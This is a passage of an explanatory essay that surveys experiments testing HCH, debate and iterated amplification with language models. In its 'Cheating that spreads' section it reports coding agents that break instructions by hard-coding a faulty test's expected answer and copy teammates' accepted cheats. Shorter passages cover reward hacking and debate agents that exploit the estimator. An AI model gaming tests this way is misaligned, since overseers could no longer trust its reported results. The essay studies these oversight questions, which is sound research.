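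These experiments were much easier to run than a deep tree, and they produced clear numbers within a few years. But in each one the experimenters knew the answer, usually because they had planted it, and could describe it in ordinary words. Christiano was most worried about knowledge that people have no words for and can't check, such as the faint patterns in ten million patient records. A probe that passes all these tests might still output what a well-informed person would believe instead of the model's latent knowledge, and nobody has a set of correct answers that would reveal the difference.

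## Which parts were tested once language models replaced the people

The models that made ELK testable also made trees cheap to run. At Ought's wage, ten minutes of a person's time cost about $4.17. If a model does that work for one cent, the six-level tree of 19,531 nodes costs $195 instead of $81,379, and a hundred answers cost less than $20,000. Copies of a model can also work in parallel, so the top-level answer no longer takes five months.

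Once language models could serve as nodes, researchers built systems far larger than anything Ought could have paid people to run. But they mostly tested these systems on questions with known answers, and most of the researchers wanted a more capable or more reliable model, not evidence about HCH. This suggests that the cost of human time was not the only obstacle to testing HCH with deep trees on hard questions.

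### Ought's programs for reading papers

Ought replaced its human participants with language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes programs that answer questions about research papers by making many calls to a language model. A developer first divides the task into a few simple steps, such as finding the most relevant paragraph and then answering from it. The developer runs the program on papers for which the answers are known, searches a record of every call for the step that failed, splits or rewords that step, and runs the program again.

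| Question | Simple split | After revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? (48 trials) | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? (20 trials) | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? (135 groups) | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

The scores come from papers the developers had set aside for the final test. The 65% is a rough figure because there were only 20 placebo descriptions, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

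The question about keeping to the treatment is close to what Hugh needed to know about the patients who left the drug trial. In 80% of its errors, the simple program reported that the paper didn't address the question when it did. Each time, the step that picked a paragraph had missed the right one, so the step that wrote the answer never received it. When the developers made sure the answering step received the right passages, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%.

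Splits that copy human reasoning helped less than one might expect. For the placebo question, the developers wrote a split based on how they read a paper themselves: list the groups in the trial, describe each one, then decide whether any of them got a placebo. They combined it with a cruder split that checked every paragraph in turn and pooled the answers. Almost all of the improvement came from the cruder split. A plain keyword search also scored 94% on that question, but only 10% at describing the placebo. Rohin Shah had expected something like this from very large trees, where going through everything replaces reasoning as a person would.

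Combining the answers to subquestions is a separate difficulty. Reppert and colleagues cite earlier research in which models got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered every subquestion correctly.

These results bear on capability, one of the four claims about the ideal. They show that splitting a question into subquestions helps when a skilled developer can see the right answers and revise the split until the program finds them, but Hugh has to choose his subquestions without that help.

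### A relay of a million moves

In the Towers of Hanoi run, a small model made 1,048,575 correct moves in a row, which would have been far too expensive to do with people. Each move required a lead of three votes, so the run took more than three million answers. At one minute per answer and Ought's wage, human answers would have cost $1.3 million.

The Hanoi run was a chain of model calls, none of which asked a subquestion. Each call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and passed on its own move and the new position. This resembles Relay, Ought's experiment with programmers, more than it resembles HCH. But Relay's programmers inherited ten pages of notes and code of unknown quality, while each Hanoi call received a short, complete description of the puzzle and didn't have to work out the purpose of earlier moves.

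Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy on purpose, because they wanted to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. They also made a smaller attempt at the other half, on multiplication:

1. Several copies of the model each propose a way to divide the problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the answers.
2. Other copies vote on the proposals.
3. The system does the same with each of the two smaller problems, down to a fixed depth.
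4. At the bottom, copies answer directly and vote on the answers.
5. On the way back up, copies propose combined answers and vote again.

With a depth limit of five and enough votes, the system solved every product of two five-digit numbers that it tried, and 95% of the products of six-digit numbers. Meyerson and colleagues carried out the splitting half of the multiplication example that Evans and colleagues gave in 2019, and the model found the splits. They didn't train a model to give the products in one step, the half that Evans and colleagues expected to be hard.

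Multiplication is also easy to split into smaller tasks, because schoolchildren learn a way to do it and language models' training data includes descriptions of that method. Meyerson and colleagues call finding good splits an open problem, and they do not rule out that some important tasks have no good split that anyone could find.

### Models that choose their own splits

A more general system lets the model decide how to divide its input. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model, as a variable in a program. Like Hugh with his two hundred pages, the top-level model doesn't read the text. It sees the text's length and opening, then writes code to look at parts of it. The code can call a fresh copy of a model on any part, for example once for every line, and save the replies for later steps.

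The copies work under nearly the same restriction as Hugh's. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a call that opens a separate context for a subproblem, solves it there, and returns only the answer to the level above.

Zhang and colleagues tried four depths of recursion. At depth 0 the model can write code but can't call other copies of itself. At depth 1 it can call copies that answer directly, and at depths 2 and 3 those copies can make calls of their own. One task is to sort nearly every line of a long text into categories and add up the results. Another is to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition, and the third is to answer multiple-choice questions about large collections of code.

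| | GPT-5: lines | GPT-5: pairs | GPT-5: code | Qwen3-Coder: lines | Qwen3-Coder: pairs | Qwen3-Coder: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 20.0 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 | 66.0 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 | 56.0 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 54.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 | 44.0 |

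(Scores are out of 100. In the GPT-5 columns, GPT-5 works at the top and the cheaper GPT-5 mini takes the calls below it.)

This is the sort of curve that Ought's film study was meant to produce, but it has one more level and cost very little. An answer from GPT-5 with calls to other copies of itself cost between 11 cents and $1.10 on average, depending on the task and the depth.

Depth helped GPT-5 most on the pairs task, where the work grows with the square of the text's length. That task has only 20 questions, but the score rose at every level. On the other two tasks, levels beyond the first made little difference. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, deeper trees usually did worse than shallow ones, though they helped on a fourth task, searching through a thousand documents. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which its copies repeat further down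 the tree when they can write code too. Someone who tested only Qwen3-Coder might have concluded that depth is harmful, just as weak models had earlier made splitting look useless.

Letting the model choose the splits also has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another, with and without hints about how to divide them.

| | All problems | Mathematics | Computer science | Chess |
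|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7% | 26.0% | 40.4% | 36.6% |
| With recursive calls | 50.6% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 93.0% |
| With recursive calls and hints | 65.6% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% |

On its own, the model found an excellent way to split up chess problems, but it split up mathematics and computer science problems so badly that it would have done better leaving them whole. Hints written by the experimenters fixed this. Ought had also found that its judges needed skilled people to design their strategies. Models now do the work on each subproblem, but in some subjects a person still has to tell them what the subproblems should be.

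### Debates with a model as judge

Debate experiments changed in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note that most empirical work now uses language models for the judge as well as the debaters. They see "some positive signs" on standard question sets in this research, including 2024 studies by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. Earlier attempts to help people with arguments from models had been discouraging. In a 2022 study described in Quanta Magazine, people who read a model's arguments for the different answers on a difficult multiple-choice test did no better than people who read none.

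A useful comparison for debate is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared the two on code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better, but only when the judge was already capable enough. Three pairs of models met this condition, including one in which Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Claude Opus 4.5 judged.

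Such a threshold is consistent with the curves Engels fitted for oversight games. Those curves are flat at the bottom, where a system is so poor at the game that a little more general ability doesn't help, and at the top, where it has nothing left to gain. The threshold also limits what the good results can show about superhuman systems, because a judge one version older than the debaters is much closer to them in ability than a person would be to a system that no expert can match.

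Using a model as the judge makes experiments cheap, but the original proposal uses a human judge, and people seem to respond to debates differently than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measures what judges believe before the debate starts, because a judge who already knows the answer can make any debate look successful. Human judges became more accurate, especially those who had been less confident. Results for model judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

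If people gain from debate where weaker models don't, experiments with model judges may underestimate how well debate works. They could also miss tricks that work only on people, as the OpenAI team's human judges had shown with the two meanings of "the iceberg".

Experiments of this kind need questions with known answers, as the sandwiching tests did. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) goes further by using debate during training, with a model supplying the feedback. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated. The paper leaves for later the tasks it calls "fuzzy", which no program can score, and describes them as the ones where such oversight would be most valuable.

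### A reply to obfuscated arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also addressed the problem that had stopped Barnes and Christiano, in which a long argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find. An earlier remedy required debaters to write out the whole argument, which gave up debate's main advantage. The new protocol still follows a single path through the argument but changes the opponent's job.

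One debater, the prover, divides an answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability without having to identify which one is false. The prover must then pick a subclaim, say whether its probability is too high or too low, and defend that judgment. If neither side knows where the flaw is, the prover can't reliably pick a probability that is wrong, so the estimator wins.

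A prover might falsely argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. The estimator can give each half of the argument a probability of 50%. The conclusion needs both halves, so it can't be more than 50% likely. To defend the conclusion, the prover would have to show that one of these probabilities is too low, which takes some knowledge of where the factors are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. But the protocol also rejects correct arguments that aren't stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims can greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a correct argument has a hundred steps and fails if any of them is false. If an estimator gives each step a 99% probability and the steps are independent,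 the conclusion looks only about 37% likely, and the prover may be unable to show that 99% is too low. An honest prover therefore needs to find a stable argument, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

The first version of the theorem mistakenly defined stability through conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one subclaim given others, instead of the overall chance of each. Three of the paper's present authors found the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The error had a precise correction, unlike the disputes about what Ought's small trees had shown.

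Nobody knows how many important arguments have a stable form. The physics arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano often needed a judge to be 99% sure of a lowest-level step, so some of the honest ones might also lose under the new rules.

Training also might not find the honest strategies. The proof establishes which strategies are best, but it doesn't provide a procedure for reaching them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play the game and found that the agents settled on degenerate strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others played in ways that conveyed no information. This suggests that training may not bring a system closer to its ideal. But the result comes from one set of controlled experiments, published a month before the corrected theorem, so other ways of training the players may do better.

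### Cheating that spreads from copy to copy

All of these experiments score a system's answers. They provide little evidence on whether a group of well-behaved members behaves well, which people must assume if they trust HCH because they trust Hugh. Meyerson and colleagues argue that very small steps should help, because a developer can limit what each call sees and does, and separate calls have little opportunity to collude.

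In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when the members can see each other's work. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, each a separate session of a language model with a programming problem to solve. One of each problem's tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly, by submitting a correct program and failing or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the faulty test the answer it expected.

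Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then gave agents a record of what their teammates had submitted.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record, and a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
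| A teammate's cheat, accepted at first and reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 96% |

(The rows come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little.)

Cheating could start without a bad member. In teams that started with an empty record, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, and Vaid traced this to the sentence about acceptance. Catching the cheats didn't stop the cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where later agents could read how it worked.

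Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, it had risen from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12%. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 of 80 after one warning, and 2 of 80 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

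A tree that uses voting relies on its copies making independent errors, and their errors are not independent if they read each other's answers before voting. HCH avoids this by design, since each copy of Hugh sees a question from above and the answers from below, but never the work of the copy next to it.

Two of Vaid's experiments suggest that the precaution helps. In one, agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of these, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. In the other, a fresh agent took over the new problem with only the first agent's notes, and the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. A fresh copy with a short message resembles a node in HCH much more closely than a team member with a shared file does.

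The agents also differ from imitated people because their developers trained them to produce work that evaluators prefer. The task offered them a choice between following a rule and passing a check. Hugh isn't scored and could just write that the test is broken. But Vaid explains the copying partly through research on human conformity, which finds that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. A faithful imitation of a person would presumably do the same.

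Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra looked fairly honest when tested alone, cheating 9% and 17% of the time, but these rates rose to 86% and 58% when one accepted cheat was in view. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Whether a group of well-behaved models behaves well as a whole evidently depends on how firmly each model keeps to the rules when others don't, and testing the models alone doesn't reveal this.

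Vaid's experiments don't address Eliezer Yudkowsky's harder case, in which a bureaucracy carries out a plan that none of its members understands, because each cheating agent had the rule in its instructions and broke it in its own code. Testing Yudkowsky's case would require a harm that appears only when many harmless pieces combine, and a way to recognize it from outside.

### Amplifying and distilling again

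Trees and debates leave out the other half of iterated amplification, which is repeated distillation.

The company Deep Cogito says it trains language models by iterated distillation and amplification. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes a loop in which a model uses extra computation to reach a better answer, then learns to give that answer with less computation. The loop covers all subjects, not only those where a program can check the result. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extends this to a model with 671 billion parameters, which did as well as DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model, with reasoning 60% shorter. The company spent less than $3.5 million on all eight of its models, slightly less than the donations Ought announced in early 2020.

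Deep Cogito calls the method an alignment strategy, but its amplification consists of techniques such as thinking step by step, checking answers and sampling several answers. The loop involves no people and does not split questions into subquestions. If the loop has a fixed point, it is a model whose immediate answers match those it would give after long thought. Such a model may be very capable, but it has no connection to anybody's enlightened judgment. The announcements report benchmark scores but not the number of rounds or any test of whether the models became more or less honest.

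Whether such loops can keep improving a model is uncertain. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested this in a small artificial language for transforming strings of text, where a program can check any answer exactly. A model tried problems, kept its correct answers, trained on them and repeated the process. It improved in every round, but the gains didn't build on each other. In every run, the original model overtook the trained one when both could make enough attempts. Training had made the model quicker at finding answers it could already find.

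The result probably wouldn't carry over unchanged to a loop that splits questions, because a tree of subquestions can reach an answer that no number of one-step attempts would produce, as the 2018 puzzles showed. But the same objection may apply to a loop that relies on repeated sampling, as Deep Cogito's partly does.

The string problems had a perfect checker. Without one, a model can judge its own answers, but Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that this fails for a structural reason. When a model sees a proposed answer, it can't reliably judge whether the answer is right, so training against its verdict makes answers more persuasive but not more accurate. Christiano described the same danger in 2020 with BAD, the model that says whatever will satisfy the people training it, though there the judges were people rather than the model itself.

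Other projects include distillation but don't repeat the process. Zhang and colleagues trained a model one-sixtieth the size of Qwen3-Coder on 1,000 transcripts of Qwen3-Coder dividing up tasks. The smaller model's scores rose by a median of 28%, even though the transcripts came from unrelated tasks. *SAGE-32B* (2026) calls its method "Distillation and Amplification", but its model also learns from a larger teacher. Neither result shows that a group of equally capable models can train its own successor, because in both cases the model learned from a stronger one.

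| Training run | How it amplifies | Who supplies the answers | Repeated | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles of 2018 | An algorithm asks subquestions | The amplified model | Yes | No |
| Deep Cogito | Longer reasoning, checking, sampling | The amplified model | Yes | Yes |
| String transformations | Sampling with an exact checker | The model itself | Yes | No |
| Recursive language models | The model asks subquestions | A much larger model | No | Yes |

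No published experiment has combined the parts by training a language model, over repeated rounds, to match the answers it gives to ordinary questions after breaking those questions into smaller ones.

### What separates these systems from HCH

Even that run would lack a Hugh, and Hubinger's hopes for HCH's safety depended on a tree made only of people. Developers first trained the nodes in current systems to imitate text from a huge number of writers, then used reinforcement learning to make them score well. These nodes are closer to the approval-seeking models in Hubinger's table, but without people between them. Hubinger found it hard to say what a tree of such models would do even with people in it.

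A tree of language models doesn't extend the judgment of any identifiable person, but a test of whether a model stays close to HCH has to record what one particular human says. The experiments above compare systems' answers with an answer key, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy. They can't show whether a tree of models has the goals Hugh would have, or whether it answers a question about values as he would after reflection.

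Better models have also reduced the need for trees. OpenAI had to cut novels into sections for GPT-3, but GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens (word fragments), enough for an average novel of the kind OpenAI used. Splitting still helps when an answer depends on nearly every line, as in Zhang and colleagues' tasks. But someone who only wants a summary can now get one without building a tree, so the commercial reason to study deep trees has weakened just as they have become affordable.

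A small version with a real Hugh would no longer be expensive. Suppose 1,000 examples in each round, the number of transcripts Zhang and colleagues used, were enough to teach a model to imitate one particular person working with the previous model. At ten minutes per example, the seven rounds needed to match a six-level tree would take that person 1,167 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. At Ought's wage, this would cost $29,000, plus the computing. Imitating one person's judgment closely may take many more examples than learning to divide up a document, but even with ten times as many, the wages would be less than a tenth of what Deep Cogito spent.
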